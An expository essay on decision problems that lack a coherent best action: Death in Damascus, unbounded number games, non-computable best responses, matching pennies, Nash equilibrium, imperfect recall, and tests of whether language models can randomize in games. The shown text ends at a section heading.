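# Decision problems with no coherent rational action and what they mean for AI goals

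## What makes a choice rational, and how that can fail

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person or a machine, should choose when it prefers some outcomes to others and is unsure which it will get. The standard rule is to take the option with the highest expected utility. This rule works only if such an option exists, as it does in everyday problems. Game theorists, philosophers and logicians have built problems that have no such option, and others that have one but no method that reliably finds it. These problems matter for artificial intelligence because researchers often write down an AI system's goal as a quantity to maximize. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes both decision theory and AI as typically trying to compute the action *a* that makes some function *f(a)* largest. A goal in that form determines what to do only if the function exists and has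 a largest value.

### An umbrella and a chance of rain

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* introduces the parts of a decision problem with the example of someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. An option is something the agent can do, such as taking the umbrella. A belief is a degree of confidence, written as a probability, such as the walker's 60 per cent confidence that it will rain. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. The walker assigns 10 to staying dry without an umbrella, 5 to staying dry with one, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

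| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5 |
| Leave it | 0 | 10 | 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 |

So the walker should take the umbrella. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. If getting wet were worth 2, carrying the umbrella 4 and walking free 8, she would rank the outcomes exactly as before, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. The calculation takes her preferences as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* presents the approach as a minimal account of rationality, which leaves aside what an agent ought to want and what it would be reasonable to believe.

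Two features make this problem easy. First, the walker has only two options, and a finite set of options always contains at least one with maximal utility (Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne 2003, *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*). Second, the chance of rain is 60 per cent whatever she decides, so she can work out each row of the table separately and then compare them. Demski and Garrabrant liken an agent in this position to someone playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but is never inside the game. Real agents are part of the world they act on, and that world may also contain copies of them or good predictions of what they will do.

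### When other agents are choosing too

A game, in the technical sense, is a decision problem in which the outcome depends on what other agents choose. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* stresses that games need no new theory of choice, because a player can treat the other players' actions as states of the world, like the weather. In one of its examples, you and a friend each pick one of two parties and cannot confer. Meeting at party A is worth 3 to each of you, meeting at party B is worth 2, and missing each other is worth 0.

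A best response is an option with the highest expected utility for an agent, given what the others do or what the agent believes. If your friend is certain to be at B, your best response is to go to B, even though A is the better party. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others. Both of you going to A is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both of you going to B.

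A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. A pure strategy picks one definite action in each situation, such as "always play rock". For repeated games, *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) defines a pure strategy as a map from each possible history of play to the next action. AI researchers usually call such a map a policy, such as "cooperate in the first round, then copy the other player's last move". A mixed strategy picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities, for example by playing rock, paper or scissors with a chance of one third each.

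Rock-paper-scissors has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because for any pair of moves, at least one player would rather have made a different one. The same is true of matching pennies, in which one player wants two coins to show the same face and the other wants them to differ. Both games have an equilibrium if the players can randomize. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium when players may use mixed strategies, though Schwarz notes that the proof assumes randomizing doesn't lower a player's payoff.

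A fixed point is an input that a function returns unchanged. A published forecast of 60 per cent turnout is a fixed point if 60 per cent of people vote after reading it. A function that swaps heads and tails has no fixed point. A Nash equilibrium is also a fixed point, because replacing every player's strategy with a best response to the others' strategies can leave them all unchanged.

### Three ways to lack a best action

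An agent may be unable to choose a best action because choosing an action makes a different one best, because every option has a better one, or because a best action exists but no program can find it in every case.

An agent's best option can change once she settles on it. Suppose the umbrella example keeps its original utilities, but a spiteful spirit now controls the weather. Before the walk, the spirit predicts very reliably whether the walker will carry the umbrella, and arranges rain if it expects her to leave it and sunshine if it expects her to take it. If she settles on taking it, she should expect sunshine, in which case leaving it would bring her 10 rather than 5. If she then changes her mind, she should expect rain, and taking it would bring her 5 rather than 0. Whichever option she expects to choose, the other is better, so her best response has no fixed point.

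The puzzle arises when the weather is already set before she chooses and she reasons by causal decision theory (CDT), the view that an agent should choose the option whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. If the spirit instead waited to see what she did before sending the rain, there would be no puzzle, since leaving the umbrella would cause her to get wet. Evidential decision theory, which also counts what a choice is evidence for, would favour taking the umbrella, because people who take it mostly get 5 and people who leave it mostly get 0.

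Philosophers call it decision instability when choosing an option gives the agent reason to prefer another. *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* (Armendt 2019) traces the modern discussion to the story of a man who flees from Damascus to Aleppo to escape Death, but Death's appointment book lists him for Aleppo. Neither city is ratifiable, meaning that neither still has the highest expected utility once the man knows he has chosen it. A programmer can produce the same effect by writing a program that computes a predictor's forecast of its action and does the opposite, which logicians call diagonalization.

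**Every option has a better one.** *The number choosing game*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a game in which you name any finite number and receive that much utility. No choice is best, because you could always have named a larger number. The post's second version, in which you may name any number below 100, has no best choice either, since 99 loses to 99.9, which loses to 99.99. Neither version involves uncertainty or anyone reacting to your choice, and the

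problem is only that there is no largest number to name. With the cap, you can get as close to 100 as you like, but without it, there are always choices that would have earned you arbitrarily more.

**No program can find the best action.** This third kind of failure depends on Alan Turing's theorem that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it eventually halts or runs forever. *Undecidable problems* (Poonen, 2012) turns this into a game with a single move. You receive a program, name a whole number, and win if the program halts within that many steps. If the program halts, any large enough number wins. If it never halts, every number loses, so all are equally good. You have a best action either way, but no program can take any game of this type and name a winning number whenever there is one. If one could, you could find out whether any program halts by running it for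 the named number of steps, which Turing's theorem rules out.

The impossibility concerns the whole family of games, because for any one program there is trivially an algorithm that prints a correct number, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is. A single game can pose the same difficulty if a strategy for it has to cover infinitely many situations. Poonen gives an example due to the logician Michael Rabin.

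In Rabin's game, a program prints an endless list of numbers. Player A names a number, player B names a second, and A then names a position on the list. A wins if the entry at that position equals the sum of the first two numbers. Infinitely many numbers never appear on the list, so B can always win by choosing a number that makes the sum one of them. But Rabin used a list for which no program can print infinitely many of the missing numbers and no others. A program that played a winning strategy for B could be used to print them, so no such program exists.

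Familiar games have the same property when they repeat forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Zame and Nachbar (1996), in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, proved that in a large class of repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some programs have no best response that another program could play. Dargaj and Simonsen found that, for players who care about their long-run average payoff, a program can have a best response but no computable one exactly when the opponent's choice of move can affect the most a player could earn in a round. This cannot happen in rock-paper-scissors, because a player who can compute the opponent's next move can always beat it.

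### Ignorance and ties

The walker with the ordinary umbrella has a best option even though she does not know whether it will rain, and better information might change which option that is. When the spirit is in charge, more information makes things worse, because learning what she is about to do unsettles her choice. The player naming numbers already knows everything relevant, so more information would not help. The halting game is closest to ordinary ignorance, because the player lacks a mathematical fact, but no method can supply that fact for every program.

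Ties are harmless by comparison. If the chance of rain were exactly 50 per cent, both umbrella options would be worth 5 and the walker could pick either. Unstable problems can produce something that resembles a tie. If she thinks she is equally likely to take the umbrella or leave it, she should put the chance of rain at 50 per cent, which makes the options equal in value. Armendt argues that deliberation tends to settle at such a point, and that the agent may then just pick. But unlike in an ordinary tie, once she knows which option she has picked, the other looks better.

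### Where the fault lies

One response is to call the agent irrational. *The number choosing game* argues that an agent who names *x* + 1 is more rational than one who names *x*, so no perfectly rational agent can exist. *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational*, a post about logical decision theory, uses a bargaining game to reach a similar conclusion. It argues that if rationality means winning, then for any agent someone can construct a problem on which a competitor does better. I find it hard to call this a defect in the agent when every possible agent shares it. A commenter on the number game proposed a milder standard, under which a perfect agent takes the best option whenever there is one.

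On this view, the fault lies with the theory. Mongin (2000) argues that optimization does not simply follow from the ordinary concept of rationality, on which a rational choice is one that is appropriate or rests on good reasons. Arntzenius and colleagues likewise give up on a single answer where no option is best, and rank the options instead. They rank asking for two years of life above asking for one.

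Armendt sets out a sharper objection to CDT from the philosopher Andy Egan. Mary is considering shooting a rival. A hit is worth 10 to her, a miss −10, and holding fire 0. She thinks she would hit, but most people who shoot have a brain lesion that ruins their aim. Since she doubts that she will shoot, she doubts that she has the lesion, so shooting has the higher expected utility and CDT recommends it. Egan finds shooting plainly irrational and concludes that CDT is false. Armendt replies that Egan applies CDT to beliefs Mary no longer has. Once she leans towards shooting, she should suspect that she has the lesion, and CDT then favours holding fire. But leaning towards holding fire makes her trust her aim again. The reply works, but it has the drawback that what Mary should do depends on when she stops thinking. Schwarz wants a decision theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires to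 its behaviour, not merely to its beliefs about what it will do.

The remaining possibility is that the fault lies in how the problem is described. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Fred, who says "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer makes any difference, so he says "0" every time and wins nothing. They call the case underdescribed because it leaves open whether Fred could have formed a lasting intention at the start. Filling in such details is legitimate, but it can turn the problem into a different one. A coin toss might save the man in Damascus, for example, but Armendt warns against "solving" a problem by adding options to it. Arntzenius and colleagues also reject an outright ban on infinite cases as ad hoc.

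The three diagnoses suit different cases. The umbrella story leaves out whether the spirit can foresee a coin toss, and the answer changes what the walker can do. The number game has no such gap, so there we have to drop the requirement that a rational choice be the best one available. In Rabin's game, the rules are complete and a winning reply always exists, but no program can find it every time.

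## Matching pennies and randomized choice

In matching pennies, two players, Row and Column, each lay down a penny without seeing the other's. If the faces match, Row takes Column's penny, and if they differ, Column takes Row's. Each cell gives Row's winnings, then Column's.

| | Column: heads | Column: tails |
|---|---|---|
| Row: heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Row: tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

If both coins show heads, Column loses and would rather have played tails. If Column switches to tails, Row loses and would rather have played tails too. If Row then switches, Column would rather have played heads, and if Column switches back, Row would rather have played heads, which returns both coins to heads. In each of the four outcomes, the loser would have won by turning over their own coin, so no pair of pure strategies is a Nash equilibrium.

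The walker and the spirit in the umbrella story were caught in the same cycle. But Column has no special power of prediction, so Row can escape by tossing her coin instead of choosing which side to show. The walker may not have this way out.

### Why the mix is half and half

Suppose Column shows heads with probability *q*. If Row plays heads, she wins a penny with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*, which averages 2*q* − 1. Playing tails averages 1 − 2*q*. If *q* is more than ½, heads is Row's only best response, so she always plays it. But then Column should always play tails, which contradicts the assumption that Column mostly plays heads. A similar contradiction follows if *q* is less than ½. Row is indifferent only when *q* = ½, and the same calculation from Column's side shows that Row must also play heads half the time. Every strategy then earns each player 0 on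 average, so neither can gain by changing, and this is the game's only equilibrium.

Suppose Row plays heads 60 per cent of the time, and Column knows this but can't predict any particular toss. Column plays tails every time and, on average, wins 60 rounds in a hundred and loses 40, so Row loses 20 pennies per hundred rounds. If Row plays heads with probability *p*, an informed opponent wins an average of |2*p* − 1| pennies from her per round. An opponent who keeps tossing a fair coin wins nothing on average, so a bias costs Row money only if Column responds to it.

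### A bigger prize that changes the other player's choice

The symmetric game makes it easy to miss whose payoffs determine whose probabilities. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, uses an asymmetric version that the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt had earlier tested on people. Row wants to match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and Column wants to mismatch. Every prize is 1 or 2 units of money except Row's prize for matching on Top, which is *k* units.

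| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row: Top | *k*, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row: Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

Let Row play Top with probability *p*. Column then expects *p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 − *p* from Left and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + *p* from Right. These are equal when *p* = ½. Let Column play Left with probability *q*. Row then expects *kq* + (1 − *q*) from Top and *q* + 2(1 − *q*) from Bottom. These are equal when *kq* = 1, so *q* = 1/*k*.

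Row therefore plays Top half the time whether the prize for it is 2 or 8, although most people's instinct is to play Top more when its prize goes up. Raising the prize changes only what Column does. Column can see the prize too, and goes from playing Left half the time to one time in eight, which makes Top worth no more to Row than Bottom. Row's average earnings in equilibrium are 2 − 1/*k*, so quadrupling the prize raises them only from 1.5 to 1.875.

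### Nash's theorem and what it needs

John Nash's existence theorem covers both of these games. His 1951 proof treats a complete set of mixed strategies as a single point, and gives a rule that moves the point. In matching pennies the point is the pair (*p*, *q*), somewhere in a square. For each action, work out how much the player would gain by switching to it outright, counting the gain as zero if switching would lose. Add the gain to the action's current probability, then rescale so that the player's probabilities sum to one:

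new probability = (old probability + gain from this action) ÷ (1 + sum of the gains from all actions)

In one example, Row plays heads 60 per cent of the time and Column plays heads 50 per cent of the time. Row can't gain by switching, because heads and tails both earn 0 on average against Column's even mix. Column also earns 0 on average but would earn 0.2 by always playing tails, so its probability of tails rises from 0.5 to 0.7 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.58. This changes the pair of probabilities, so the original pair wasn't an equilibrium.

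The rule is continuous, meaning a small change in the starting point causes only a small change in the result. The set of possible points is closed, bounded and convex (the average of any two points in the set is also in it). Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function from such a set to itself has a fixed point.

That point has to be an equilibrium. A player's current payoff is an average over the actions she uses, so at least one of those actions does no better than the average and has a gain of zero. The rule adds nothing to that action's probability and then divides it by one plus the sum of the gains. Since the probability stays the same at this point, the sum must be zero, so the player cannot gain by switching actions.

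The argument relies on these conditions:

- There are finitely many players, each with finitely many actions. The game of naming the largest number fails here.
- Players may choose any probabilities they like, and they randomize independently of one another. A predictor that foresees the coin breaks this.
- A mixed strategy is worth the average of its outcomes, so randomizing itself costs nothing and earns nothing.
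- A player who moves more than once can carry out any mixture of complete plans, which may require her to remember what she has already done.

Brouwer's theorem does not guarantee that applying the rule repeatedly will reach the fixed point. Whether players who learn from repeated play reach it is a separate question.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are rational numbers. Nash found games with whole-number payoffs in which every equilibrium uses irrational ones. Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, show that a program can still play an equilibrium of such a game, because some equilibrium has computable probabilities whenever the payoffs are computable numbers. The program assigns each action an interval between 0 and 1 whose length is that action's probability. It then generates the binary digits of a random number one at a time, stopping once they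 determine which interval contains the number. Finite one-shot games therefore avoid the problem that arises in some repeated games, where no program can play a best response.

### The price of finding one

Even when an equilibrium exists and a program can play it, finding it may be very slow. It is easier in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If the players forget nothing, algorithms solve these games in polynomial time, so the computation needed grows manageably with the size of the game.

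For games in general, researchers usually settle for an approximate equilibrium. In an equilibrium with error ε, no player could gain more than ε by switching strategies, with payoffs scaled to run from 0 to 1. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews what is known about how hard it is to find one. If the error has to shrink as the game grows, the problem is PPAD-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD.

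*On the Limits of Anonymity in Equilibrium Computation* (2026) defines the class through a puzzle called End-of-Line. You get one end of a line in an enormous network, and circuits that compute the next and previous points, and you have to find another end. Another end must exist because the network is finite and the line cannot loop back into itself. But following the line could take exponentially many steps, and nobody knows a faster method that always works.

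An algorithm by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta finds an approximate equilibrium of a two-player game with *N* actions each, to within a fixed error ε, in time roughly *N* to the power (log *N*)/ε². That is slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential. Polynomial-time methods can get within about 0.31 of equilibrium. Golowich (2026), in *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games*, proved that the slower algorithm is close to the best possible if two conjectures hold. Deng and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by OpenAI of the first conjecture, PCP for PPAD. The second, ETH for PPAD, states that solving End-of-Line takes close to exponential time.

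Despite its name, ETH for PPAD survives the October 2026 refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. That hypothesis limited how fast an algorithm could solve 3-SAT, a logic problem. OpenAI and then Anthropic, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published algorithms that beat the limit. Deng and colleagues point out that the PPAD version already allowed for speedups of that size. Results that relied on the original hypothesis have lost that support, but they could still be true, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) observes.

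Deng and colleagues also show that allowing larger errors helps little. With an allowed error of 1, every set of strategies would count as an equilibrium. Yet for any fixed error below 1, there is some fixed number of players at which no polynomial-time method can find an equilibrium within that error, if ETH for PPAD holds. Anyone who predicts that the agents in a large game will play an equilibrium is assuming that they have solved a problem for which no fast general method is known.

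### Why would an indifferent player toss the coin?

When Column tosses a fair coin, heads, tails and every mixture of the two give Row an expected payoff of exactly 0. A common complaint, for which Halpern and Pass cite Robert Aumann, is that Row then has no reason to randomize. In equilibrium, every action that a player mixes among must have the same expected payoff as the mixture, so the mixture is never strictly better than any of them. The complaint is stronger in the lopsided game, where Row has to play Top half the time to keep Column indifferent, even though she doesn't care about Column's indifference for its own sake.

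For zero-sum games, John von Neumann had already given an answer in 1928. He proved that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value, an average payoff that Row can guarantee herself with a suitable mixture and that Column can prevent her from exceeding. In matching pennies the value is 0. Row guarantees it by tossing the coin, whatever Column does, whereas laying down heads guarantees only −1. So a player who fears that her opponent can follow her reasoning has a good reason to toss.

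In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz is wary of this as general advice. Choosing the option with the best worst case is not a defensible rule in most decisions, and the argument for it in zero-sum games assumes that the players can replicate each other's thinking. A player who has good evidence that Column favours heads should play heads.

Von Neumann's reply also doesn't give the equilibrium when the game isn't zero-sum. In the lopsided game with *k* = 8, Row can guarantee herself an average of 1.875 by playing Top one time in eight. In equilibrium, she plays Top half the time. That also earns 1.875 if Column plays its equilibrium mixture, but only 1.5 if Column always plays Right, so a cautious Row would choose one in eight. That choice isn't stable, though. If Column expects it, Column will always play Left, and Row should then play Top every time and earn 8.

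John Harsanyi proposed in 1973 that nobody needs to randomize on purpose. Suppose each player's payoffs vary slightly for private reasons. Row is equally likely to get a tiny bonus or a tiny penalty for playing heads, and only she knows which. If she thinks Column is equally likely to play heads or tails, the bonus or penalty breaks the tie, so she strictly prefers one action. Column can't see the bonus or penalty, so to him Row seems equally likely to play heads or tails. Harsanyi proved that in almost all games every mixed equilibrium arises in this way as the variations shrink towards zero. The account depends on these variations existing and staying private, so it doesn't help a player whose payoffs are fixed or whose opponent can see everything that influences her choice.

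Aumann's own solution, from 1987, was to read the probabilities as beliefs. Each player makes a definite choice, and "heads with probability one half" describes the other player's uncertainty about it. An equilibrium is then a set of mutually consistent beliefs, and the puzzle about motives disappears because nobody tosses a coin. But this reading also removes the advice, since Row learns what to expect from Column but can play either face. That does no harm while Column can't predict her choice, but it hurts her if Column can find out what players like her usually do. Von Neumann's reason for tossing a real coin then applies again.

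### When tossing the coin costs something

Nash's proof assumed that randomizing doesn't lower a player's score. Halpern and Pass drop that assumption in a version of rock-paper-scissors where each player picks a program to play the game. A player scores 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, minus 1 if their program always plays the same move or 2 if it randomizes.

This game has no equilibrium. Before costs, a mixture's payoff is an average of the payoffs of its definite moves, so against any opponent at least one of those moves does as well as the mixture, and it costs one unit less. So neither player randomizes in an equilibrium. But if neither randomizes, one of them can always do better by switching moves, as in ordinary rock-paper-scissors. The same argument works for any costs, as long as the three definite moves cost the same and randomizing costs more.

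Halpern and Pass reach the same result without penalizing randomness itself. Suppose each step of computation after the first 10,000 lowers a player's payoff. A program that randomizes with fair coin tosses cannot produce a chance of exactly one third in a limited number of tosses, because *T* tosses have 2^*T* equally likely results and no whole number of them makes up a third. It can get exact thirds by tossing twice, assigning three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and starting again on the fourth, but then its running time has no upper limit. Playing a definite move always takes little computation, so there is again no exact equilibrium.

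The two failures differ greatly in size. In the 10,000-step game, a program can toss coins until its free steps run out and then play rock, and its opponent can gain almost nothing by exploiting the tiny bias. The game has no exact equilibrium, but it has a near-equilibrium so close that no player should care about the difference. In the game with costs of 1 and 2, however, a player who gives up randomizing saves as much as a win is worth.

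The equilibrium returns if randomizing doesn't reduce a player's payoff. Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists when players can choose at random among finitely many deterministic programs and only the program they end up running counts against their payoff, given finitely many possible inputs and computable payoffs. The assumption that randomizing has no penalty is often fair, since tossing a coin takes little effort. A player's choices also need to be unpredictable only to the opponent, so if the opponent has limited computing power, a sequence that looks random to them is enough.

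Randomizing can take more computing resources for one player than for the other. Orzech and Rinard (2023) constructed games with a single equilibrium in which one player's probabilities are exponentially more complex than the other's, and so take far more memory to store and sample from with known methods. Randomizing can also reduce the computation a player needs. Halpern and Pass give the example of testing whether a large number is prime before a deadline, when a randomized test might finish in time but every deterministic test would be too slow. In that case the randomized strategy is strictly the best, and Aumann's complaint no longer applies.

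### A striker who forgets

The analysis so far has also assumed, without saying so, that players remember their earlier choices. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adapts an example that Philipp Wichardt published in 2008 into a penalty shoot-out. The striker picks left or right before the whistle, and again just before she kicks, by which time she has forgotten her first choice. She can shoot properly only if the two choices match. If they do, she is playing matching pennies against the goalkeeper, who dives left or right.

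Neither player can favour a side in equilibrium, for the same reason as in matching pennies, so the only candidate is for both to randomize 50:50. But a striker who tosses a coin at each decision makes conflicting choices half the time. Against a goalkeeper who dives each way equally often, she would do better to choose left at both decisions, which earns her 1 on average instead of 0. Once she does that, the goalkeeper should always dive left. The game therefore has no equilibrium, even though it is finite and randomizing carries no penalty.

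Nash's proof fails because averaging two of the striker's strategies no longer averages their outcomes. The average of "always left" and "always right" should go left-left half the time and right-right the other half, but a player who tosses a new coin at each decision can't do that. Averaging her probabilities gives her a fair coin toss at each decision, so she goes left-right a quarter of the time.

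The player would have an equilibrium again if she tossed a coin once before the game and followed the result both times. Tewolde and colleagues reject this fix because following the result requires memory, and the player in their example has none. Their objection is fair, but it also shows that one bit of memory would be enough to restore the equilibrium.

Another way to recover an answer is to weaken the condition for a rational choice. The weaker condition treats the striker at each decision as a separate agent, and requires only that neither agent can do better by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. 50:50 meets this condition. An equilibrium of this kind always exists if each agent reasons by causal decision theory. It does not always exist under evidential decision theory when the player cannot tell which of her decisions she is facing, because deviating now is then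 evidence that she deviates in the same way at the other decision.

A weaker test can accept a bad answer. Tewolde and colleagues describe a single forgetful player who earns 2 by going right twice, 1 by going left twice, and less than 1 if her choices differ. Going left twice passes the test because changing only one choice lowers her payoff, and it would still pass if going right twice earned a million.

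It is hard to tell whether a forgetful game has a true equilibrium, at least as hard as telling whether a system of polynomial inequalities has a solution in the real numbers. *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) characterizes when an equilibrium exists in games where everything that players forget can be traced to forgetting their own past actions. A single forgetful player with no opponent always has a best strategy, but finding it is difficult. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, compared search methods on 61 such problems. Regret matching, a family of methods already very successful at solving large two-player zero-sum games, consistently beat the standard methods, often by orders of magnitude. However, all of these methods look for strategies that small adjustments cannot improve, and such strategies may fall short of the best.

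Forgetful players can arise in realistic settings. Tewolde and colleagues (2024) give the example of a driving assistant that has to judge a driver's skill while privacy rules forbid it to store anything about the person. A team whose members cannot talk to each other is in the striker's position, and so is a program that must act in the real world without knowing what it did in an earlier simulated test. Better memory does not always help. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) contains a game in which giving one player perfect recall leaves both worse off.

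### Can language models randomize?

Language models write by sampling each word, or piece of a word, from a probability distribution, but the eight models tested in *Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) mixed poorly even in the simplest case. Yang and Zhang asked each model to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise, repeating the request 100 times for each probability. As the stated probability rose, the share of "1" answers jumped abruptly instead of rising gradually. When asked for "1" 49 per cent of the time, models answered "0" almost every time. Raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's sampling temperature, which controls how much the wording varies, to its maximum made essentially no difference.

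Foster repeated this test on newer models in November 2026 and combined it with the lopsided pennies game to distinguish players that pick the wrong mixture from players that pick the right one but can't carry it out. The subjects were three commercial models (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three with downloadable weights (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Each decision in the game took place in a new conversation. The prompt described a one-time choice against "another participant", listed both sides' earnings in dollars, and gave no hint about randomizing. No money changed hands. Foster varied the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which they appeared, which mattered a good deal.

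All six models responded to their own prize when they reasoned before answering. At *k* = 8, they chose Top in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, although the equilibrium rate is half. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 per cent of people also chose Top. At *k* = 2, the models' rate was near the equilibrium 50 per cent only because Foster had balanced the order of the options. Gemma 4 picked whichever action came first in all 1,440 of its replies as Row.

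Most models playing Column chose Left less often when *k* rose from 2 to 4, as they should, but hardly changed how often they chose it when *k* rose to 8. Foster's tests rejected the equilibrium frequencies for every model in both roles at both higher prizes.

The models had often worked out the correct answer. Foster read a random sample of 68 replies. In that sample, every reply from Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, and every reply from Haiku as Column, computed the equilibrium mixture and then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 wrote that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one", and chose Top.

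Aumann's reading would allow this in a single game against a stranger. Top can even be the better choice. At *k* = 8 it beats Bottom whenever Column plays Left more than one time in eight, and Nemotron as Column played Left 47 per cent of the time. A Row player who expected an opponent like Nemotron would be right to pick Top and would average more than 4 units from it. The habit is risky because many users may hand their decisions to the same model. An opponent who has met one copy can then predict the next, which removes the uncertainty that made a definite choice harmless.

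The stated-probability task removes the opponent and the prizes. Foster asked for nine different probabilities, from 1 to 99 per cent, and measured how far the models' frequencies differed from them on average. A model that always gave the more likely answer, and split evenly when asked for 50 per cent, would be off by 15.4 percentage points. When the six models reasoned without help, they were off by 15.5 to 18.7 points. Reasoning roughly doubled Qwen3.8's error, from 9.1 points to 18.4.

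Showing the models their earlier choices replaced one pattern with another. At a probability of one half, five of the six models switched letters in at least 80 per cent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4's ten-decision sequences contained exactly five of each letter, a split that ten fair coin flips would produce only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Zhang had seen the same balancing of counts when they asked for ten answers at once. The overall frequencies look right, but an opponent who keeps count can often predict the next choice.

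Foster then let the models request random numbers between 0 and 1. The table gives errors in percentage points. Even perfect play would produce errors by chance of about 2 points for the commercial models and 1 point for the others.

| Model | Error on stated task, no randomizer | Error on stated task, with randomizer | Game decisions using it (*k* = 4 and 8) | Error in game, with randomizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
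| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | nearly all | 2.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 85% | 4.8 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.7 | 1.0 | 94% | 5.4 |
| Qwen3.8 | 18.4 | 1.4 | 62% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 | 3.0 | 38% (*k* = 8 only) | 12.0 |
| Gemma 4 | 17.6 | 0.9 | 7% | 19.1 |

A model with a random number generator can thus carry out a given mixture, but it doesn't always choose to use the generator. Gemma 4 requested a number in 98 per cent of its game decisions at *k* = 2 and in almost none once its own prize for Top went up. Nemotron nearly always requested one but still played Column badly, so a random number doesn't help much if the model uses the wrong probabilities.

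To measure how much an opponent could gain from the remaining errors, Foster used half of each model's replies to find the opponent's best definite action and the other half to measure what that action earned. Even with the randomizer available, an opponent could earn about 4 to 14 per cent more than its equilibrium payoff against Qwen3.8, Gemini, Gemma 4 and Nemotron. The 4 to 14 per cent is an average over both roles and every prize, so the gain in a single situation can be larger. Against Haiku and Luna, the gain was indistinguishable from zero. For comparison, an opponent who knew that Row always played Top would play Right and earn 2 units instead of 1.5, a third more.

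*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) also separated the decision to randomize from the ability to do it. Five models competed in pairs, racing seven horses each, and before every round each model received a randomly chosen horse that it could use or ignore. Picking at random is the equilibrium in this game. The weaker models ignored the suggestion regardless of the prompt. The stronger ones tended to follow it against strong opponents when the prompt stated that random play was the equilibrium, but chose deliberately against weak, predictable opponents. Ten tournaments per pair is thin evidence, but choosing deliberately against a predictable opponent is consistent with a best response, and scoring models only on how closely they matched the equilibrium would have counted it as an error.

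Foster advises people who delegate such decisions to give the model both the probabilities and a random number generator whenever they know the right mixture. If the model must also choose the mixture, Foster suggests auditing its choice frequencies before deployment, which can expose a bias but will not remove it.

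## Death in Damascus and predictors that foresee randomization

In matching pennies, a coin toss protects Row because Column cannot foresee how the coin will land. A coin toss may not protect the man who fled from Damascus to Aleppo. Allan Gibbard and William Harper turned his story into a decision problem in 1978. In their version, a person dies on a given day if and only if Death's appointment book lists the city they will be in that day. The entries are written weeks ahead, based on highly reliable predictions. The man knows all this but cannot read his own entry, and he has to choose whether to stay in Damascus or leave for Aleppo.

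### Advice that reverses itself

Let death have a utility of −10 and survival 0. Nothing the man does now can alter the book's entry, so under CDT he weighs the outcomes by how likely he currently thinks each entry is. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that the entry is Damascus. Staying then has an expected utility of 0.8 × −10 = −8 and leaving has 0.2 × −10 = −2, so he should leave. But he trusts the predictions, so once he decides to go to Aleppo, he becomes nearly certain that the entry is Aleppo. The expected utility of going is now close to −10, and that of staying is close to 0. If he changes his mind and decides to stay, the values swap again.

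Neither city is ratifiable, since each looks worse than the other once he knows he has chosen it. Other problems with predictors do have a ratifiable option. In Newcomb's problem, you can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she expected you to leave the open one. Whatever she did, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more than taking just the closed one. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) notes that taking both is the only ratifiable choice. Yet most people who take both get just $1,000, so a ratifiable option, which you won't want to switch from once you've chosen it, can still leave you with a poor result.

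Evidential decision theory does not produce the cycle. Solomon (2025) points out in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that an evidentialist who thinks the book infallible expects to die in either city, and so is indifferent between them from the start.

### Deliberation that comes to rest

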